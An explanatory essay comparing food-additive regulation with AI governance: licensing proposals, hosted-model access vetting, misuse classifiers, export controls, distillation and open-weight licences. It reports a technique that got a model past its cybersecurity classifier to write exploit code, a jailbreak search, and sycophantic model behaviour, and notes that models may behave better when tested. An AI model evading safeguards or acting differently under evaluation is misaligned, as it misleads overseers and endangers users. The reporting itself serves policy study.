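The supplier cannot know how much preservative ends up on the squash, because that depends on what happens in the processor's factory. So the supplier must only provide a pure product with a correct label, and the processor is responsible for the residue. If an inspector finds 90 parts per million instead of the permitted 65, the squash is legally adulterated even if the supplier did everything right, and the processor is at fault.

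Limits also vary with the food. Dry breakfast cereal may contain up to 50 parts per million of the antioxidant BHA, while active dry yeast, which people eat in much smaller amounts, may contain up to 1,000. A powdered drink mix may contain up to 90 parts per million, but the finished drink only 2, so the label must tell people to dilute the mix enough. At the full 90 parts per million, each gram of powder must make at least 45 grams of drink. Nobody checks that people follow the directions at home, but most have their own reason to, because a drink at several times its proper strength would taste bad.

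### From a daily intake to a limit

To set limits, regulators usually start from an acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. If animals show no harm from a new preservative at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators typically divide that dose by 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. The acceptable daily intake is then 1 milligram per kilogram, or 15 milligrams a day for a 15-kilogram child.

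Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the preservative in yogurt. A child who eats a lot of yogurt might have 200 grams a day, and might already get 5 milligrams of the preservative from sauces and soft drinks. That leaves 10 milligrams for 200 grams of yogurt, or 50 parts per million. If 30 parts per million preserves the yogurt well enough, the regulator can set the limit there.

This calculation works only if the regulator knows where else the preservative is used. If the yogurt limit is 50 and a cereal company starts using the preservative without telling anyone, the same child might get another 5 milligrams from breakfast. That would bring the child's total to 20 milligrams, a third above the acceptable intake, even though every approved product was within its limit. The hundredfold margin makes harm unlikely here, but several undisclosed uses could reduce that margin.

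### The European Union's list

Under Regulation 1333/2008, the European Union's main law on additives, food makers may use only the additives on a positive list. The list gives the foods in which each additive is allowed and usually a maximum level. Some low-risk additives have no set maximum, and food makers may use as much as they need to achieve the intended effect.

To get on the EU list, an additive must be safe at the proposed level, its use must not mislead consumers, and it must meet a technological need that food makers could not reasonably meet in another way. American law requires evidence that an additive has its intended effect, but not that food makers need it. Unlike American law, EU law also has no general exemption letting a company approve its own additive, although flavourings and enzymes come under separate laws.

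### Red No. 3 and the revision of old approvals

US approval of an additive does not expire, and the company that benefits from it has little reason to ask for a review. Revising an approval can take a long time, as it did for Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and cocktail cherries. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye from cosmetics and from medicines applied to the skin because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. It remained legal in food, although US law forbids the FDA to approve any colouring that causes cancer in animals.

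Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022, and it withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food in January 2025. Food makers have until January 2027 to comply, 37 years after the ban in cosmetics. The delay may have done little harm, since the FDA said the dye causes cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans. But this should have been an easy case, because the agency had accepted the evidence in 1990 and the law left it no discretion.

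BHA may follow. The US National Toxicology Program has described it since 1991 as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in people. *A New Recipe for GRAS?*, a 2026 overview by the law firm Akin, covers the FDA's request for information about BHA.

The EU tried to solve this problem by ordering a review of every additive it had approved before 2009. The review has run years late, but it has produced some quick decisions. In May 2021 the EU's food safety authority concluded that it could no longer rule out that titanium dioxide, a white colouring, damages DNA. Food makers had to stop using it by August 2022.

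### Ingredients that companies approve themselves

The largest loophole in the American system is an exemption in the 1958 law. A use of a substance needs no approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe, a status known as GRAS. Congress did not want the FDA to have to review ingredients such as salt and vinegar. The evidence of safety must be as good as approval would require, and it must be public. But a company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, and it need not inform the FDA. Companies have been able to do this for nearly 70 years (PBS News, *What additives are in your food?*, 2026).

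Nobody knows how many ingredients have entered the food supply in this way. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the food industry, estimated about 1,000 in human food. The FDA now uses that figure as its lower bound for human and animal food, assumes an upper bound of 3,000, and uses 2,000 as its main estimate.

An expert panel of the flavour industry's trade association has cleared another 1,740 substances, all flavourings. These are less hidden because the association publishes its conclusions. Adding them to the FDA's main estimate gives roughly 3,700 substances that companies or their trade association have cleared.

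Companies can also notify the FDA voluntarily. By March 2025 the agency had finished with 1,215 notices. It had no questions about 79% of them, found an insufficient basis for 2%, and stopped evaluating the remaining 19% at the company's request. A company can withdraw its notice if the FDA's questions become difficult and still sell the ingredient. Companies that volunteer for review presumably have better evidence than those that do not, so weak evidence may be more common among the ingredients that the FDA has never seen.

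Some of those ingredients have hurt people. In 2022 the FDA received nearly 400 reports of illness, including more than 130 hospital stays, from people who had eaten a frozen lentil dish. Its investigation pointed to tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, and in 2024 the agency concluded that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption. A notice would have given the FDA a chance to ask for safety data before anyone ate the flour, though it might not have prevented the outbreak.

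### The attempt at reform in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*. The rule the agency proposed on 11 August 2026 is much weaker. Companies would have to notify the FDA of new ingredients before marketing them, but could start selling without waiting for an answer. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that the FDA acknowledges it has no power to require approval.

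The agency would take up to 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete, then 180 days to evaluate it, and could extend the evaluation twice by 90 days. A slow review could last more than a year while people ate the ingredient. A company that withdrew its notice would no longer meet its duty to notify, so withdrawal would be less attractive than it is now.

For ingredients already on sale, companies could instead send a short statement of what the substance is and how they use it, without explaining why it is safe. The FDA would publish these statements, so the rule would at least produce a list of what is in American food, which would help with the kind of intake calculation described above.

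Failure to notify the FDA would not by itself make a food illegal. It would only make the agency more likely to examine the ingredient later, but the agency may never learn of an ingredient that nobody reports. The consumer group CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but criticised its lack of clear enforcement and the gap it leaves for chemicals already in use. *Self-GRAS No More?*, from the law firm AGG, predicts a significant legal challenge. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and most new duties would begin 18 months after a final rule took effect.

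The FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year. The agency could not estimate the benefits because it lacks data on the harm that unapproved ingredients cause. Any regulator that wants to justify a reporting duty faces this difficulty, since the duty is meant to produce the missing evidence.

Other proposals would go further. Senator Roger Marshall's November 2025 bill would require notice at least 120 days before a new use and within two years for existing uses, according to Congress.wiki's *Better FDA Act of 2025* (2025). New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned three additives, including Red No. 3, and made companies disclose the ingredients they had cleared themselves. The state Assembly passed it 106 to 32, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) reported.

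### Sudan dyes and melamine

Approval rules do little to stop someone who is willing to use an illegal chemical. In February 2005 the UK's Food Standards Agency announced a recall of foods made with a Worcester sauce that contained contaminated chilli powder. Someone had coloured the powder with Sudan I, an industrial dye that has caused cancer in animals and was already illegal in food throughout the EU.

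Tracing was more useful. Food companies had used the sauce in soups, ready meals and many other foods, and the recall eventually covered more than 500 products. Without records of who had bought the sauce, the authorities would have had to test each product or warn people not to eat whole categories of food.

The recall is an imperfect test of the EU's tracing law, though, because Article 18 of the general food law had applied only since 1 January 2005 and companies were relying largely on records they already kept for their own reasons. The chilli powder had also entered Britain in 2002, so people had been eating it for more than two years before tracing could begin. The EU began requiring tests on imported chilli in 2003, too late to catch this batch.

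In China in 2008, contaminated infant formula made about 300,000 children ill and killed at least six. Suppliers had added melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, to watered-down milk so that it would pass dairies' protein test. Melamine was not a permitted ingredient, but dairies did not routinely test for it.

Much of the milk passed through collection stations that bought from many small farms, where inspection was weak. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, had such a good reputation that the government had exempted it from routine inspections. It had received complaints for months before the public recall in September 2008. Regulators in many countries then began to test for melamine. These tests made the same fraud harder to repeat but would not have revealed a different chemical.

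### Why the scheme mostly works

In ordinary cases, the people who use additives are businesses with names, premises and customers they want to keep. An inspector can visit the factory, and a rival or a supermarket can buy the product and have it tested. A food maker also gains little by exceeding a limit, because extra preservative costs money and may spoil the taste. Most companies would therefore want to do roughly what the law requires anyway.

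The frauds happened where these conditions were missing. Adding melamine to milk was profitable, the milk came from many small suppliers, and the usual test could not detect melamine. To prevent fraud, a regulator has to look for undeclared chemicals, which requires different skills from checking whether a declared additive exceeds 65 parts per million.

How well approval works is hard to quantify. Sudden illness from an approved additive used within its limits appears to be rare, though some people have allergic reactions. A small rise in cancer over several decades would be much harder to notice, and harder still to trace to one ingredient. So there is good reason to think that approval prevents gross errors, but less reason to be confident that it prevents slow harms.

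### Proposals to license AI models like medicines

Several AI researchers have proposed requiring government approval before the most advanced AI models are released. They also usually cite the FDA, but for its regulation of medicines and medical devices rather than food additives. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, bases its proposals mainly on the FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical devices. It proposes approval gates during development and before release, at which the developer would have to prove that the model was safe enough to proceed. Regulators would see the evidence directly instead of relying on the developer's summary, and industry fees would help fund the regulators.

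Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether such a system could work. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of compulsory testing and a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They then list the conditions that make this possible for medicines and compare them with AI:

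| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, which stays the same after approval | A model that others can alter by fine-tuning or by adding software |
| Identifiable companies | Developers are well known to the regulator | The original developers are well known, but cheaper development could bring in many more |
| Tests that measure the risk | Established measures of harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
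| Visible testing | Developers register trials, and outside experts help to run them | Developers do much of the testing privately and document it inconsistently |
| Visible development | Hard to sell an unapproved medicine through doctors and insurers | Large training runs use data centres that others can observe, but smaller projects may go unnoticed |

The lack of good tests is probably the hardest problem. When the FDA reviews a medicine, it can compare results from thousands of patients who took the same molecule. Evidence about one version of an AI model may not apply to an altered version, so a regulator cannot pool results as easily. Developers often test models through red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. But as Carpenter and Ezell note, this tends to cover only dangers that someone has already imagined, just as stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis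 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of Chinese milk missed melamine for the same reason. Unlike a food, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

Approval before sale would also come too late for some risks. A medicine that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone, but someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run as well as for release. A regulator would then have to decide before anyone could test the model, based mainly on the developer's security and plans.

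Besides letting a regulator block a product, an approval requirement gives companies that regularly release new products a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. A drug company needs the FDA's permission for each new product, and new products earn most of its profit. An AI company that releases a new model every few months should have a similar reason to cooperate, but someone who modifies a model once, publishes it anonymously and never deals with the regulator again would not.

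Even drug companies don't always keep their promises after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies of these medicines, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of later monitoring would need some way to enforce that condition after release. Threatening to withdraw approval would have limited force if the model's weights had been published.

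Williams and colleagues later suggested that approval could extend to altered AI models, with developers having to show that a modified model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. Medicines have similar rules. A company that makes a generic medicine has to show that it is equivalent to the original. In Europe, a manufacturer that makes a major change to an approved medicine needs approval again, while a minor change may need only a notification.

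This would keep trivial changes out of the queue, but the comparison with generics is strained. A generic is supposed to do what the original does, whereas people modify AI models to make them do something different. It would also be hard to tell major changes from minor ones, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a safeguard.

An additive regulation usually covers a substance rather than one company's product, so any food maker may use the substance within the limits without applying for separate approval. A regulator could similarly approve an AI model once for stated uses and hold downstream developers responsible if they went beyond them. This would take less work than approving every modified version, but the regulator would have far more uses to assess for a general-purpose model than for a preservative in fruit squash.

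The GRAS exemption also shows the risk of letting companies decide what needs approval. If an AI law let developers decide that a model was too ordinary to require review, the regulator might not learn about those models until something went wrong. In a 2024 report on the FDA, the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that requiring approval is valuable partly because it makes companies produce information. The GRAS exemption supports this view, since the FDA still has to guess how many ingredients it has missed.

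Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for AI approval may not yet exist. American drug regulation took decades to develop. The government gained the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale in 1906, began to review them before sale in the 1930s, and required proof that they worked in 1962. Registration and incident reports could give AI regulators similar experience before they gain the power to refuse approval. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, this kind of learning depends on surviving the early mistakes, and the worst harms from AI might be difficult to recover from.

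## AI models kept on the developer's servers: vetting users and limiting changes

A supplier can't monitor what a buyer does with a drum of acid after delivery, or take it back. A company that hosts an AI model can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts at any time, because they never receive the model itself. Software on the company's servers can screen each request and refuse it. If customers may fine-tune the model, the company can inspect their training examples, test the altered version and delete it.

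In 2022 Toby Shevlane made an early case for this arrangement, which he called "structured access". He argued that developers should let people use an AI system without giving them a copy, so that the public could benefit from its safe uses but could not easily alter it or use it dangerously. In 2026 two companies applied the idea to models that could help hackers.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose their users

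Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models. Their schemes differ in who may join and in what members get.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations at first | Anthropic selects organisations that maintain important software | The whole model, from everyone else |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Any customer | Each request | Its own answers on cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation |
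| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Membership of the earlier scheme | The version without cybersecurity safeguards, from everyone else |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults with a paid plan, companies, governments | Identity, account security and intended use | Looser safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its planned work | The newest specialised security model, unless OpenAI gives a further approval |

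Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it judged the model better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a head start" in repairing flaws before attackers had similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported that partners agreed to use the model for defence and to share what they learned. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Even if all of them joined, only a small share of the organisations with software to defend would have access.

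### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model at the same price. Fable 5 resembles denatured alcohol, the altered product that most customers get, and Mythos 5 resembles the pure alcohol reserved for approved customers. A buyer of denatured alcohol can try to remove the additive in private, but a Fable 5 customer cannot do the equivalent because the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

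The alteration consists mainly of classifiers, separate AI systems that check the traffic for signs of misuse. If a biologist asks Fable 5 how a mutation would affect a virus used in gene therapy, a classifier will probably flag the question, and Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, will answer it instead. The biologist will see a notice of the switch.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block after tests in which Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised software did, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier given only the question cannot reliably distinguish legitimate from harmful purposes. Anthropic therefore chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry for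 the time being.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier should gain access only to the harmless requests in that margin. Consumers lose almost nothing from the hundredfold safety margin for food additives, but this one denies legitimate users answers.

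Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent such techniques completely, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before many people use them. It also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

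Hosting a model makes it easier to keep its safeguards hard to defeat. When someone gets around a classifier, the company can replace the classifier for every user at once, whereas Purdue had to wait for pharmacies to use up their stocks of the old OxyContin.

Anthropic kept the same division in its next release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September but released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

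### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, was formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Members get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, such as analysing malicious software or testing their own defences. OpenAI's rules allow this work only on systems members own or have permission to test.

An individual must be at least 18 and pass an identity check that includes showing a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in, so someone who steals only the password cannot use the account. OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who turns these protections off.

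Organisations apply by describing their security work and naming the account they will use. After approval, the safeguards loosen only when an administrator enables the access for particular staff or projects. Members may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, the company also accepts requests sent by software only from approved network addresses.

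These questions resemble the ones EU law requires chemical sellers to ask, but OpenAI can keep checking customers after the first sale. Even so, a consultant who probes a client's website and a thief who probes a stranger's may send identical requests, so the company has to rely largely on what customers say about whether they have permission. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

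### How the US government took two models off the market

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop every foreign national from using them. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

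The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control law, which governments normally use for goods such as weapons and for sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known time the US had used these powers in this way.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud-computing arm was a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

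Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it says government testers called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks" in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

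This worked remarkably well as a recall because customers had no copies to return. No government could have withdrawn a chemical from so many buyers in one evening. But although the order was aimed at foreigners, it also took the models away from Americans, including the security teams that Glasswing was meant to help. A developer that hosts its own models can see in detail what its users ask but often knows very little about who they are. A rule based on nationality would require it to identify every customer, which OpenAI does only for people who want extra access.

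The government also had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June technique would score low on the first measure, because other models could already do the same things. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

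### Resold accounts and stolen keys

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, but a grey market does. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who offer access to Claude at as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, so much of this diversion is probably harmless in itself. Some sellers deliver a weaker model than the one the customer paid for, which makes the real discount smaller.

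Some of these sellers also pass their customers' conversations to Chinese AI companies, which can train models on them. Intermediaries have evaded checks on location, payment and identity, and Uren expects them to adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. He notes that the June controls would probably have stopped them, but only by blocking all other users as well.

A thief can also use the account of a customer who has passed every check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole an API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use a model. They used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Vetting the key's owner more carefully would not have helped. A list of approved network addresses, like the one for GPT-6 Cyber, would make a stolen key harder to use.

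The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group had stolen data from several victims before Anthropic cut off its access. Revoking access limits further harm but doesn't help people the user has already hurt.

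Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging because attackers had good reason to want the stronger models and apparently had to use weaker ones. However, Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about nine weeks of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model against its terms of service, and Anthropic has published three counts:

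| Period | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts it calls fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| May to July | Alibaba | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The first count comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the second from a letter to US lawmakers that Uren describes, and the third from the September misuse report, as covered by the radio station WDEZ. The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

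The average account in the April to June campaign sent about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. At the peak of the later campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Accounts that busy should be easier to notice, yet the campaign still reached 151 million exchanges over the three months. Closing accounts does little to stop a campaign if the operator can open new ones.

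On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February claims when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June claims in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

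In September, China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies by calling their allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

How much the accused companies gained is unknown. The number of exchanges measures how hard someone tried to copy a model, and the disclosures do not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restraining these competitors, told lawmakers that the copying would help China match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner.

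Distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's outputs, has no close counterpart in chemical controls, because a customer does not learn to make an acid by using it. It begins as diversion, through accounts the developer never meant to open. It can end as substitution, if the copy becomes an alternative to the original. The developer cannot revoke the copy, and the company that made it may release it with weaker safeguards or none. Fable 5's classifiers therefore also send suspected distillation requests to the weaker model, which lowers the quality of the outputs a copier can collect.

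The US government has been cautious about punishing the companies. Uren reports that in mid-June it held off on adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The same concern weakens US pressure on sellers of fentanyl precursors.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting a hosted model achieves little once anyone can download one that is equally good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, which now include the strongest open-weight ones, had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023.

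If those averages applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between July and November 2026. The real gap could well be longer, because Epoch made its estimates before Mythos Preview and based them on general test scores. A model can match another on those scores while remaining well behind at hacking or biology.

Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report are more specific but cover only easy tasks. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a company known for publishing its models' weights, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduced the demonstration, so restricting that ability protected nobody. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another hosted model, could do the same work, so a user whom Anthropic refused could also have gone to a competitor. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of difficult attacks, and the tests do not show that Kimi K2.7 could match it on those.

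A delay of a few months can still help a great deal in cybersecurity. Most of the benefit of a drug shortage ends with the shortage, but a repaired software flaw stays repaired when attackers get better tools. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws when Glasswing began. The benefit depends on how many of them the owners then fixed, which is a smaller number and harder to establish. A short delay helps less in biology, where no repair is as quick as a software update.

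### Refused researchers and concentrated power

Fable 5's safeguards send a request to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affect some users more than others. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and nearly all of them triggered the switch, the overall rate could still be below 5% even though biologists could hardly use Fable 5. Anthropic plans to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, starting with a small number.

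Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. Three weeks later, the classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government diverted more of them, this time during routine programming. A company will tend to block too much when blocking too little could get it suddenly shut down and blocking too much brings only complaints.

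Applicants can also be refused without being able to find out why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing the document check and still being refused. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but OpenAI has admitted that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members, who had to apply again. Its support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it, and the scheme is not open in every region.

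An EU authority that decides whether someone may buy a restricted chemical must apply criteria set out in law. OpenAI's criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves the company broad discretion. Anthropic's first partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that such schemes widen the gap between organisations that can get the best defensive tools and those that cannot. Small hospitals and local councils are more likely to be among those that cannot.

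Hosting also lets a company weaken a product without telling its customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on its usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the policy a day after the launch, when researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". While a customer can have a laboratory test denatured alcohol that seems too weak, someone who gets a poor answer from a hosted model may not know whether the model was incapable or the company had limited it.

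Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers who modify a model without enough access to it, or enough information about it, may be unable to identify the risks of their changes. Keeping the weights on a server protects the safeguards, but it also means that only the original developer can examine the whole model.

Most of the evidence about these controls therefore comes from the companies that run them. No independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available when it came out, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public knows their findings mainly through Anthropic's summaries. Outsiders could check some of the claims without access to the model's weights. They could apply for access under weak pretexts, or send Fable 5 the same harmless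 and suspicious requests each month, then publish how often the company made the wrong decision.

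## AI models whose weights are released: safeguards built in before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that hosting provides. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot reverse this release in the same way or monitor what people do with their copies.

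Any control therefore has to be in place before release. The developer can attach a licence that forbids some uses, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### What licences forbid and who enforces them

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses that involve violence, terrorism or the exploitation of children, along with many other uses, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with the same list. Most of the popular models have no such conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with a use policy, and 3.4% belonged to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate use policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking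 Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the well-known families without use clauses. Someone who objects to Meta's conditions can switch to one of these without breaking any licence.

Licence conditions also disappear as models move downstream. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses by issuing the application under permissive terms. EU law requires each seller of explosives precursors to tell the next business about the restrictions, and inspectors can check that they do, but AI licences have no inspectors.

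In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. This breached Meta's terms, which prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", according to the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its terms.

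The breach is clear, but it is less clear whether it caused any harm. The researchers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean", and they did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service. The case came to light only because they published a paper about it, and otherwise Meta would probably never have known.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts. Developers had plenty of opportunities to sue. For example, the licences of open image generators almost universally prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that made such images.

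Henderson and Lemley think a developer that sued to enforce an open-weight licence might well lose. Such a licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, and copyright may not cover weights, which are numbers that a computer produced in training. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to license. The developer could claim breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to ban, partly because developers also write terms that discourage honest research and competition.

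Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer's licence must require licensees to keep the hidden label that marks content as AI-generated. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled the label. If the developer hosts the model, it can also cut off the licensee's access, but a licensee who has downloaded the weights can keep using them without authorisation.

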